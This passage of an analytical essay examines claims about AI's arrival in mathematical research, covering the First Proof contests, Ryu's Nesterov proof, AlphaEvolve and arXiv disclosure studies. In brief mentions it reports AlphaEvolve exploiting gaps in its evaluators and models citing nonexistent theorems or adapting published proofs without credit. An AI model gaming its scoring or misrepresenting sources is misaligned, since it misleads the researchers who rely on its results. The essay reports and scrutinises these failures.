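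According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI and Google had each solved several questions that the other had not, and together they had at least partly solved as many as eight. If all eight count as full solutions, the two companies had solved only three of the same questions.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempt as a "fast sprint". James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried the questions over a weekend on a model that was still in training. It immediately solved the same two questions as the public models, and as training continued it solved at least three more, including Spielman's. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. They also had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT for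 checking and style, and for some questions they picked the best of a few attempts.

The rules allowed no mathematical input from people. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, published in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, argues that OpenAI broke them. Judging by the company's own description, that seems right, at least where staff steered the model back to a strategy. That doesn't mean people supplied the proofs. Knowing which approach to retry is valuable, but the proof still has to be worked out. OpenAI admits that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

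Aletheia, Google DeepMind's entry, is an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes proofs in English, checks them and revises them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that six of Aletheia's answers were accepted by most of the experts who assessed them. Google said there was "absolutely no human intervention", but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

Nobody formally graded the answers either. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board, and verdicts changed. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported on the day the proofs came out that OpenAI's chief scientist at first thought six of the company's proofs were probably correct. Within a week, the company no longer thought so about one of the six.

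Aletheia's work on the seventh question shows why checking was so hard. It produced two versions of its answer, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden error. The question also concerned a family of symmetry groups that specialists in this context assume to be "linear", although such groups need not be in general. A checker who didn't know this unwritten convention could reject a sound proof for leaving out a condition that no expert would bother to state.

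Abouzaid complained that the models made mistakes no human who understood the words would make. Litt said the models produced perhaps eight solutions, more than he had expected, along with "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

### Was it "over half"?

Quanta says the models solved "over half the problems", with varying levels of autonomy, which is true of the entrants' combined results. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* puts the total at "at least six of 10", and the higher estimates reach eight.

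It is much less clear whether any single system solved more than half of the problems. OpenAI's model solved exactly half, and Aletheia solved more than half only if the disputed proof counts. The organisers gave no official score, and their later comparison of the two batches lists the autonomy of the February systems as "not verified".

Quanta also leaves out how the models available to mathematicians in February did on the ten questions. Those models answered two, or three with a lot of extra engineering, and the other successes came from internal systems at two companies. This result matters most for Quanta's story because Kakaes's turning point depends on mathematicians trying AI for themselves.

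### The second batch

The organisers controlled the whole test for the second batch. They accepted only systems built on models the public could use, ran them on their own cloud account between 28 May and 1 June 2026, and allowed 24 hours with no human interaction. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and make them check one another's work.

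The questions came from new contributors and had human proofs of up to eight pages. Before accepting them, the organisers tested them on several strong public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. This makes the set somewhat harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas.

Thirty specialists refereed the answers, most of them during two days at Harvard. The organisers gave each system an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, to hide its identity, and two or three referees read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee trusted a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to see the correction.

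Seven of the ten questions got at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness on five each, and Princeton's harness on one. The Princeton and ProofCouncil runs had technical faults, and ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6, which its underlying ChatGPT model had solved alone. Scientific American gave AI a C– in its headline and scored the best system "six or seven" out of ten because some answers were on the borderline of passing.

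Before the test, contributors described how hard their problems had been for people.

| Problem | Field | Contributors' estimate of human effort | Systems that passed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Quick for someone who knows an earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 |
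| 5 | Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 |
| 7 | Topology (Sarkar's lemma) | A few hours | 4 |
| 8 | Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Not long once you know the trick | 3 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

The time mathematicians spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved Problem 6 for about $11, although the problem came out of months of work by two mathematicians. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of a few full days. The comparison on Problem 6 slightly favors the systems, because they were given the lemma to prove, while the two mathematicians were working on a larger conjecture and had to discover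 which lemma was worth proving.

Similarity to published work was a better guide to which problems the AI systems could solve. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about how short and wide a strip of paper can be if its ends are to be joined into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had solved the original after about four years of intermittent work, and he rewrote it for First Proof so that nobody could just quote the published theorem. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble the published one. All three successful systems adapted his proof to the new setting, in places keeping even his labels, and two of them did not cite his paper. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would have flagged such a submission from a human as plagiarism.

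The systems did more than copy, though. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, by a different route from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Problem 3 came closest to an open question, because nobody had a complete answer to it. It concerns a set of weights that add up to 1, each included independently with probability p. The problem was to find every p for which the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove that this holds when p is at most 10<sup>−46</sup>, and suspected that it holds up to ⅓. ProofCouncil missed the connection to a 40-year-old conjecture on which their proof relied. Instead, it proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number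 k and p = 2/k for k of at least 6, and gave counterexamples for every p between ⅓ and 1 except ½. The referees accepted these results as correct and new, so a marking scheme written in advance could not have covered them.

Wrong answers tended to work through the routine steps thoroughly but handle the hard one carelessly. On Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributing it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem. Abouzaid told The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

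Persistence helped, but it was expensive. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Nature reported that the systems had not matched top mathematicians, which is fair, although no single mathematician would have been comfortable working in all ten fields.

The systems did much better on the third batch, in October 2026. The organisers again ran every system themselves, with one attempt per question, and now allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, running on newer models, had solved nine of the ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven for $36 in total. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Citations had improved but were adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

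### Litt's obstructions in hindsight

Time was the most misleading part of the comparison between contests and research. Litt was right that people need months or years to produce a good paper, but this is little guide to how long a model needs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October 2026 each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Long context and long-term planning therefore seem to be smaller obstacles to proving a given statement than had been claimed. Many problems that had occupied people for months evidently had proofs short enough for a model to find in a single session.

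Consistency was an obstacle for longer. In June, proofs from the best public systems still had gaps behind phrases like "standard arguments", so a mathematician who wanted to use one had to check every line. Harnesses and better models had reduced the problem by October, and formal proof in Lean avoids it for any argument that a system can formalise.

In the second batch, the systems did best on questions that resembled published work, so scarce data still seemed to matter. By the third batch, scarce data no longer kept any of the ten problems out of reach.

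Unclear rewards are the hardest obstruction to assess. Rewarding a correct proof turned out to be feasible, even when the proof is written in English, but rewarding a good question may be harder. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. First Proof tests the last and best-specified stage of research, so even a perfect score would leave this obstruction untested.

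Litt's view had changed by the spring. Quanta quotes Litt's blog post on the first batch, in which Litt thought the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

### College and graduate school

Kakaes suggests that if AI entered "an ambitious college math program" with the Olympiad, First Proof was "arguably" the moment it finished graduate school.

The part about college is reasonable. Any mathematics department would welcome a student who scored 35 points at the IMO, and that student would arrive with a talent for solving problems but no research record. The main difference between the models and such a student was that the models had read far more.

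The comparison to graduate school was too generous in February 2026. Howlett describes the questions as the kind one might give a talented graduate student, so answering them is part of such a student's work. But a doctoral student also has to find a worthwhile question with a supervisor's help and stay with it for years, which First Proof didn't test, and to write the result up intelligibly and credit other people's work, which the systems did badly. The comparison was premature even for problem-solving. Contributors thought that advanced graduate students could manage Problems 8 and 10 of the second batch, but in June none of the four public systems produced a passing answer to either.

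The comparison also understates what the systems can do, because a doctorate covers one narrow field. The ten February questions came from fields that hardly anyone combines, so few new PhDs could solve even two of them in a week. OpenAI compared the systems with an academic department that had the right mix of specialists, which might conceivably solve many of the questions in that time. In February, the systems covered as wide a range of fields as a department, but every line of their work needed checking, as a student's might.

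Kakaes's claim about the speed is better supported. In only seven months between the Olympiad and the first batch, AI went from school-level problems to lemmas that working mathematicians needed. OpenAI says its First Proof work built on its Olympiad model. If so, the contest result was more closely connected to research than Kakaes's caveat implies, although nobody outside the company could have known this in July 2025.

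## Whether the medals led mathematicians to use AI in research

Kakaes's account depends on whether the Olympiad persuaded doubters to try the models. Quanta covers five examples in enough detail to ask when the work began, which system the mathematicians used and whether the Olympiad prompted them.

| Work | Began | Main AI system | Open to the public? | Link to the Olympiad in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
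| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | January 2025 | AlphaEvolve | No | None |
| Nesterov's method | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Yes | Ryu paid more attention to language models afterwards |
| Hypercubes in Bruhat intervals | Autumn 2025 | FunSearch, then AlphaEvolve | FunSearch only | None |
| Maps into flag varieties | Unknown; finished by January 2026 | Gemini Deep Think and FullProof | Deep Think only | None |
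| Schmitt's conversations with models | During 2025 | Several chatbots | Yes | None |

Ernest Ryu's case is the only one with a stated link, so Kakaes's causal claim depends heavily on it.

### Ryu tries ChatGPT

Ryu works on optimization theory, the study of how to find the lowest point of a function. According to Quanta Magazine, he noticed in the summer of 2025 that language models had become much better at mathematics and began using them to prepare lecture notes, mostly to fill in details of proofs he half remembered. Sometimes a model found a mistake in his reasoning or a simpler proof than the one in his notes.

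Ryu was sceptical but optimistic, and wanted to see for himself what the models could do. One evening in October, he gave ChatGPT an open problem that he had attempted a few times. He knew ten people who would be glad of a solution, though he didn't think it was the most important problem in his field.

### What nobody had proved about Nesterov's method

The problem concerns convex functions, whose graphs look like a bowl or a valley, with no separate dips to get stuck in. The simplest way to the bottom is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the steepest downhill direction. After k steps, the remaining height above the minimum is at most some constant divided by k. Nesterov's method is faster, and its bound is a constant divided by k². In a common version, each round has two moves:

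x<sub>k+1</sub> = y<sub>k</sub> − (1/L)∇f(y<sub>k</sub>)

y<sub>k+1</sub> = x<sub>k+1</sub> + (k/(k + 3))(x<sub>k+1</sub> − x<sub>k</sub>)

The first line is an ordinary downhill step, where ∇f is the slope of the function f and L limits how quickly that slope can change. The second line goes further in the direction of the latest progress. The fraction k/(k + 3) grows towards 1, so the method builds up momentum.

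*Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) explains that mathematicians already knew that the values f(x<sub>k</sub>) approach the minimum, and how fast, but not whether the points x<sub>k</sub> converge to a single point. Kakaes writes that for 42 years nobody could prove that the method converges to the optimal value, which is broader than the question that was open.

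A valley with a flat floor shows the difference. Suppose the floor stretches from −1 to 1, with a wall rising on each side. A ball could roll back and forth across the floor, climbing slightly less far up the walls each time. If the climbs shrink toward zero, the ball's height approaches the minimum, but the ball might keep crossing the floor forever, so its position would never settle. This can't happen in a valley with a single lowest point, because there the ball can approach the minimum height only by approaching that point.

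Uijeong Jang, Ryu's co-author at UCLA, and Ryu first solved a simplified version that replaces the separate steps with a rolling ball. The ball's position X at time t obeys

X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

The term with 3/t is friction, which weakens over time. On a flat floor, it makes the ball's speed fall in proportion to 1/t³, so a ball moving at speed C/t at time t will travel a further distance of C/2, however large t is. The standard bound on the ball's speed also has the form C/t, so it can't rule out one more crossing, however late. Earlier researchers had proved that the ball settles under stronger friction, r/t with r above 3, by showing that two integrals along its path are finite. Their estimates fail at r = 3, the value that corresponds to Nesterov's method.

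The new proof avoids those integrals. For any lowest point z, let

E<sub>z</sub> = t²(f(X) − f<sub>min</sub>) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖².

This quantity never increases and never falls below zero, so it approaches a limit. Now suppose that the ball keeps returning to the neighbourhood of two different lowest points, a and b. Subtracting E<sub>b</sub> from E<sub>a</sub> cancels the terms for height and speed, and leaves

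tD′ + 2D = E<sub>a</sub> − E<sub>b</sub>,

where D is the ball's squared distance from a minus its squared distance from b. The right-hand side approaches a limit, which forces D to approach half that limit. But D is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the ball is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever it is near b. D cannot keep returning to two different values and also approach a limit, so a and b must be the same point.

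### Twelve hours with a model that was usually wrong

The subtraction looks simple in hindsight, but Ryu and several other researchers had missed it in earlier attempts. ChatGPT did not find it immediately either, and Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of its arguments were wrong.

Ryu and Jang had to check each reply, reuse the sound parts, and recognise which ideas were promising and when an approach was exhausted. This work was worthwhile because the model could rule out dead ends much faster than they could.

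Ryu had the proof for the rolling ball after about 12 hours, and he and Jang announced it on X on 21 October. They then asked ChatGPT to adapt that proof to Nesterov's actual method, and announced the full result on 24 October. Jang and Ryu are confident that they could have adapted the proof themselves in a day or two. Starting with the simplified version mattered more, because GPT-5 and later models failed when asked to prove the full result directly.

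On 24 October, three other mathematicians sent them a separate proof of the full result. It built on the announcement from three days earlier and also covered spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

An early version of the paper claimed partial results for weaker friction, with r between 1 and 3. Jang and Ryu later found an error in ChatGPT's argument that invalidated all of these results. They had checked this part less carefully because it was not their main result.

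Jang and Ryu also report that GPT-5 Pro could produce a complete proof for the rolling ball from one well-written prompt, on the third try. The prompt includes a suggestion to look at pairs of points to which the ball might keep returning. They consider this a mild hint, although it is also how the crucial subtraction begins. The reply they print relies on a lower bound for a quantity that includes minus an integral, but nobody had shown that integral to be finite. The reply then uses this bound to conclude that one of the two integrals in the older approach is finite, which Jang and Ryu themselves suspect may be false. The reply has the right idea, and their own argument would repair it, but it isn't a complete proof as printed.

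Mathematicians who dismissed AI models as too error-prone therefore had a point even in October 2025. Ryu succeeded because he was willing to read a lot of wrong proofs and knew enough to find the errors.

### Did the Olympiad send Ryu to ChatGPT?

Kakaes says that Ryu became more interested after the Olympiad, which doesn't mean that the Olympiad was the reason. In his quotes in Quanta Magazine, Ryu talks about his own experience with the models, not about the contest. Jang and Ryu don't mention the Olympiad in their paper.

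The effect of the medals is hard to separate from the effect of better products because they came so close together. OpenAI announced its Olympiad score on 19 July 2025. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025), a guide to using AI in mathematical research. Mathematicians who tried chatbots again after that would have had a much better one to use, whether or not they had heard of the medals.

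GPT-5 scored more than twice as many points as o3 on MathArena's Olympiad test, a large improvement for anyone who used OpenAI's models. Ryu could have noticed a change of that size while preparing his lectures.

According to OpenAI, the company had not used its Olympiad methods in GPT-5, so the contest could have contributed to Ryu's proof only by attracting his attention.

News of the medals may well have influenced Ryu, perhaps by making him try the models sooner or take them more seriously. But seeing a chatbot correct his lecture notes would have given him a good reason to try it on research anyway. His case fits Kakaes's account but doesn't show that the Olympiad was necessary.

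### AlphaEvolve began six months earlier

The 2025 medals can't have prompted the AlphaEvolve study, since Tao and his three colleagues began it that January. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain their method in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* using a puzzle about networks. The goal is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A traditional search starts with a network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that help, while AlphaEvolve changes computer programs instead.

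1. The user supplies a simple starting program and a second program, the evaluator, which scores results. For the puzzle, the score could be the number of lines, with a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop.
2. Gemini receives some of the best programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores what it produces.
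4. The programs with the best scores become the material for the next round.

Searching among programs helps because many of the best mathematical objects are orderly, so a short program can describe them. A messy network that is only fairly good often has no short description, so the search is less likely to get stuck on it.

Calling a language model is slow, however, and a traditional search can test far more networks in the same time. So for most problems, the team had AlphaEvolve write search methods instead of programs that build the object directly. Each method gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to Gemini can then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

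The team also used a "generalizer mode", in which a program had to work for every size of a problem and the evaluator tested it on many sizes. This was harder but led to some of their most interesting results, because people could read the winning program and look for a general rule.

By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve matched or slightly beat the best known result on 59 of the 67 problems. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert in the relevant field could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where no one on the team was an expert.

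The team still had to choose suitable problems and write good evaluators. When an evaluator tested a condition only at selected points, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the gaps between them. Advice also made a large difference. One problem asked for the smallest possible Nikodym set in a finite plane of q² points. Through every point of the plane, there must be a line that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out at most about q log q points. After the team told it that a set could leave out about q<sup>3/2</sup>, which is far more when q is large, it found such sets. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

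The Olympiad matters to this project mainly as a source of tools. For a related problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Google DeepMind had used versions of Deep Think and AlphaProof on Olympiad problems. This connection between the contest and research is more direct than the one Kakaes describes, because it doesn't depend on anybody changing their mind. The proof for the four-dimensional version was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team had to check it by hand.

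Quanta Magazine says the team had tried all 67 problems by late May, but the published list includes Problem 6 from the July Olympiad, so the team must have tried at least that one later. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement of the tiles in Problem 6, which the language models had failed to find at the contest. Contestants also had to prove that no arrangement could use fewer tiles.

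### The hypercubes

Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson had also worked with AI before the 2025 medals. Ellenberg co-wrote the paper that introduced FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 predecessor to AlphaEvolve. Williamson published a paper in 2022 that grew out of AI experiments.

They and three colleagues met at a programme at Brown University in September 2025. They all wanted to know the largest possible value of the d-invariant, the measure of complexity for pairs of card shuffles that Kakaes describes. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* that the question suited a machine because there are far too many pairs of shuffles to check them all, but a computer can calculate the d-invariant of any one pair quickly and reliably.

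For a deck of n cards, with n even, the mathematicians could construct pairs with a d-invariant of 2n − 4, and they wanted to know whether this was the maximum. They first used a free version of FunSearch with a model from the French company Mistral, at a total cost of about $10. After a small change by hand, one of the programs it produced almost matched their construction.

Wagner then ran AlphaEvolve for them inside Google DeepMind. The prompt included the existing bound and a request for a general construction, and ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" After several hours, the results still seemed to grow roughly like 2n. The team left it running overnight, and by morning it had produced a program whose results grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. The language-model output for the run would have cost about $70 at public prices.

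Most of the program did nothing useful. When n is a power of 2, the useful part amounted to numbering the cards from 0, writing each number in binary and reversing its digits. In a deck of eight, card 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The full order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second shuffle in the pair is the same list backwards.

For a deck of 2<sup>m</sup> cards, this pair has a d-invariant of m × 2<sup>m−1</sup>. With 8 cards that is 12, the same as the earlier construction. With 16 cards it is 32 instead of 28, and with 1,024 cards it is 5,120 instead of 2,044. The mathematicians then proved that the shuffles between the two in the Bruhat order form a hypercube whose dimension is also m × 2<sup>m−1</sup>. No hypercube for a deck of that size can have more than twice as many dimensions.

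AlphaEvolve had tried reversing binary digits earlier in the run but dropped the idea. The team scored programs on every deck size from 10 to 50 cards, and those early versions did badly unless the number of cards was a power of 2. A later program used the idea again and handled the other sizes. Ellenberg and colleagues say a slightly different scoring rule would have rewarded the idea the first time.

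Williamson stressed convenience in explaining what had changed for him, telling Quanta Magazine that he could now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken two weeks two years earlier. Older machine-learning methods could also make surprising discoveries, but they required programming skill and a lot of time training neural networks. A tool that removes this work will attract mathematicians whether or not it wins medals.

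### Maps into flag varieties

Ravi Vakil's project is harder to date relative to the medals, because Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026) do not say in *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* when they began using AI. Their preprint appeared on 12 January 2026.

A flag in three-dimensional space is a line through the origin together with a plane that contains it. In higher dimensions the nesting continues, and the flag variety is the space of all such flags. Vakil, Jim Bryan and Balázs Elek wanted to understand how polynomials can map a sphere into this space. They replaced ordinary numbers with a finite number system of q elements, so that there were finitely many maps to count. Conventional computer calculations had already given them strong evidence for a formula.

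In three dimensions, the maps have two degrees, d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, which describe how complicated they are. If d<sub>1</sub> is at least 1 and smaller than d<sub>2</sub>, the number of maps that send one chosen point to a fixed flag is

(q − 1)²(q + 1)q<sup>2d<sub>1</sub> + 2d<sub>2</sub> − 3</sup>.

With q = 2 and degrees 1 and 2, for example, there are 24.

The team gave Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased Google DeepMind system called FullProof a series of questions that led up to the general formula. The systems solved some special cases but could not generalize from them. When the mathematicians read the solutions closely, they noticed that a map into one level of the flag could always be extended to the next level in the same number of ways, even when the maps differed in a way that might have affected the count. They worked out what the corresponding statement should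 be in every dimension and used it to write new questions. The systems then proved the formula and, when asked, a stronger theorem that implies it.

Vakil thinks the paper very possibly would not exist without AI. That is good evidence that the models were useful, but it doesn't explain much about why he tried them. Two of the five authors, Freddie Manners and George Salafatinos, worked at Google DeepMind during the project, and Salafatinos had built FullProof. Few mathematicians who read about the medals would have had such help. The Olympiad may have encouraged the collaboration, or Google DeepMind may have been looking for mathematicians to test its tools, or both may be true.

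### Schmitt's conversation partners

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich told Quanta Magazine that language models gradually became useful to talk to over the course of 2025, as "good conversation partners" whose answers were often wrong. Many colleagues give up on a model when most of its answers are wrong, while Schmitt is willing to ignore the bad ideas and keep the good ones. His account suggests that patience, which an Olympiad score does not increase, also helped determine who adopted AI.

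By September 2025, Schmitt was leading a project that tests models on research-level questions, which Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) describe in *IMProofBench*. Bryan, who co-wrote the flag variety paper, contributed questions. They might have taken part because of the Olympiad, or because they already used the models and wanted to test them.

One of Schmitt's own questions produced a new theorem. It concerns certain numbers that geometers calculate from spaces of curves, where each number depends on how a fixed total is divided among n exponents. In the simplest case, the exponents e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub> add up to n − 3 and the number is

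(n − 3)!/(e<sub>1</sub>! × … × e<sub>n</sub>!).

With six exponents, the even split 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6, while the uneven split 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1. Schmitt conjectured that the most even split also gives the largest number for more complicated curves, which have no such simple formula.

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) traces the conjecture to a hackathon on OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve. Schmitt credits Gómez-Serrano with inspiring the event and says that recent research with such systems gave him the idea for his test problem. He took up a new tool because of other mathematicians' research with AI, and he does not mention the Olympiad.

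Schmitt then gave the conjecture to several models. Some gave false counterexamples, and one cited a nonexistent journal article. But several attempts by o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro arrived at the same strategy, and Schmitt published one of GPT-5's proofs almost unchanged. He calls the theorem a "neat little result" on the borderline of what is worth publishing.

The success of o3 is the best evidence here for Kakaes's emphasis on attention. Henkel's guide includes o3's results from contests held before the Olympiad, so mathematicians could already use it when the medals were announced. It did badly in MathArena's Olympiad test, yet it found the way to prove a small new theorem. Some of the ability that mathematicians discovered later in 2025 was probably there before July, but nobody had asked the right question. A widely reported medal could have encouraged people to ask. However, this is one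 short proof, and if o3 failed more often than GPT-5, it would have been much less rewarding to work with.

### Other routes to the same tools

Henkel supports the first part of Kakaes's argument more directly. In his guide, he calls Gemini Deep Think's Olympiad score a landmark and urges mathematicians to learn how to use AI, so the medals impressed at least one person writing for researchers. But he gives AlphaEvolve equal prominence, and anyone who started using AI after reading the guide might have done so because of either AlphaEvolve or the Olympiad score.

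Henkel also explains why people who tried the models were likely to be disappointed at first. Most researchers still didn't have access to the strongest systems. Human judges accepted 43% of the proofs in a collection of more than 5,000 by language models. The models were also worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in other models' proofs, which helps explain why Ryu had to check everything himself.

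OpenAI announced its Olympiad result 19 days before it released GPT-5. Mathematicians who began using chatbots for research between those dates had no better public model from OpenAI to attract them, so the medals would be a more likely reason. None of the feature's examples is known to have started then.

Some mathematicians adopted AI because companies approached them. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a project to translate Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, started the project with Viazovska in early 2024. In autumn 2025, several AI start-ups contacted the team, looking for problems to test their products on. The team welcomed the help, accepted AI-written contributions and corrected them where necessary.

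One of the companies, Math Inc., then stopped communicating and finished the translation in early 2026 without the team's agreement. Team members worried that the company would take credit for almost two years of their work. The two sides have since come to an arrangement. The Olympiad may have made the start-ups more interested in mathematics, but the team already had a reason to want the help they offered, because the work was tedious.

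Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, had been giving talks about the new technology before he wrote his essay in March 2026. He says that Math Inc.'s work and First Proof prompted him to write about how disruptive AI could be for the profession. He mentions the Olympiad in one sentence, as a step between ChatGPT's poor performance in 2022 and the results of 2026. He was surprised that Google DeepMind's system solved six First Proof questions, and suspects that many others were too, so the July medals had evidently not settled for him whether AI could do research.

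### The people who tried and gave up

None of the people Kakaes names clearly fits his description of doubters who tried AI after the Olympiad. Tao and Gómez-Serrano had been using AlphaEvolve since January, and Ellenberg and Williamson had been using AI for years. Schmitt noticed a gradual improvement, and Vakil's reasons are unknown. Ryu comes closest, but he was only sceptical. Kakaes interviewed many mathematicians and may have heard from some who fit the description but whom he did not name, though readers have to rely on his account for this.

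A journalist looking for examples of useful AI will also find successes much more easily than failures. Tao warned Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." Even Williamson, who is enthusiastic, said his experiments usually don't work. The AlphaEvolve study is unusual because the team set out to report every problem they tried, including those on which the system did poorly. The system's success rate still can't be applied to mathematics in general, since the team mostly chose problems with a quantity that a computer could score.

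Kakaes argues that the Olympiad made mathematicians pay attention to AI and that they then found the models useful. Suppose a mathematician read about the medals in July, asked a chatbot about a research problem, got a false proof and gave up. That case would support the first claim but count against the second. It would leave no paper for Kakaes to write about, and nobody knows how many such cases there were.

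## Which date best marks the change

A few well-documented cases can't show when mathematicians in general began to work differently. Two studies from 2026 counted papers instead, which gives a rougher picture of far more people.

There are four main alternatives to July 2025. In spring 2025, Tao and three colleagues were already getting new results from AlphaEvolve. Late in 2025, AI companies released models that could work for long periods with little supervision. In early 2026, AI systems answered First Proof's research questions and began to solve minor open problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture. The best date depends on whether the change is in what AI can do, what mathematicians think of it, or how they work. Changes in how they work are the easiest to measure.

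### What authors disclosed

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before a journal publishes them. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), Jin, Ke and Sui collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted there between 1 March and 20 August 2026 to find out how many authors said they had used AI and for what.

There were too many papers to read by hand, so Jin and colleagues gave each one to a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a questionnaire. The model searched for statements about AI use and had to support every answer with a quotation from the paper, but it did not assess the mathematics. The researchers count AI use as substantive if the authors report help with constructing a proof, formulating a problem, formalising or verifying an argument, or another part of the research itself. Help with language, code or references does not count.

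| Month in 2026 | Mathematics papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| August (to the 20th) | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

Substantive use of AI rose from 1.39% of papers in March to 14.09% in August, nearly doubling between July and August. Of the 1,712 papers involved, 1,225 reported help with a proof. Most of the 2,764 authors (84%) appeared on only one of these papers, so the increase did not come from a few enthusiasts. Almost 12% of combinatorics papers disclosed substantive use, compared with 2% in numerical analysis.

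The March figure fits poorly with Quanta's date, because eight months after the Olympiad only about one mathematics paper in 70 disclosed substantive help from AI. The study doesn't cover the months before March, but a rough estimate is possible. The share grew by about 44% a month from March to June. If it had grown at that rate since the Olympiad, it would have been below 0.1% in July 2025, or about three papers. Nobody knows whether growth was that steady. If it was, the mathematicians who Kakaes says were "soon" using AI to prove new results were a very small group.

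Authors decide for themselves what to disclose, so the real figures are probably higher. In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by mathematicians and other scholars, called for more transparency, so some of the rise in July and August may come from authors starting to disclose what they were already doing. Jin and colleagues were also still checking samples of the model's answers by hand. Misreadings affect the trend less than the level, because the same model was used for every month.

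### A break in March 2026

Contaldi (2026) avoided the problem of disclosure by counting the papers authors post rather than relying on what they say about AI. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for dates when arXiv's growth suddenly changed.

The number of papers posted each month has grown roughly exponentially for three decades, so its logarithm follows something close to a straight line. Contaldi's model lets that line bend. With one bend, and leaving out the adjustments for the time of year and the number of weekdays in a month, it is

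ln N(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

where N(t) is the number of papers at time t, τ is the date of the bend and c is the change in the growth rate after it. A computer tries every month as a possible τ and keeps the one that fits best. An extra bend always improves the fit a little, even if nothing happened, so Contaldi used a score called the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for every extra parameter. A bend is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

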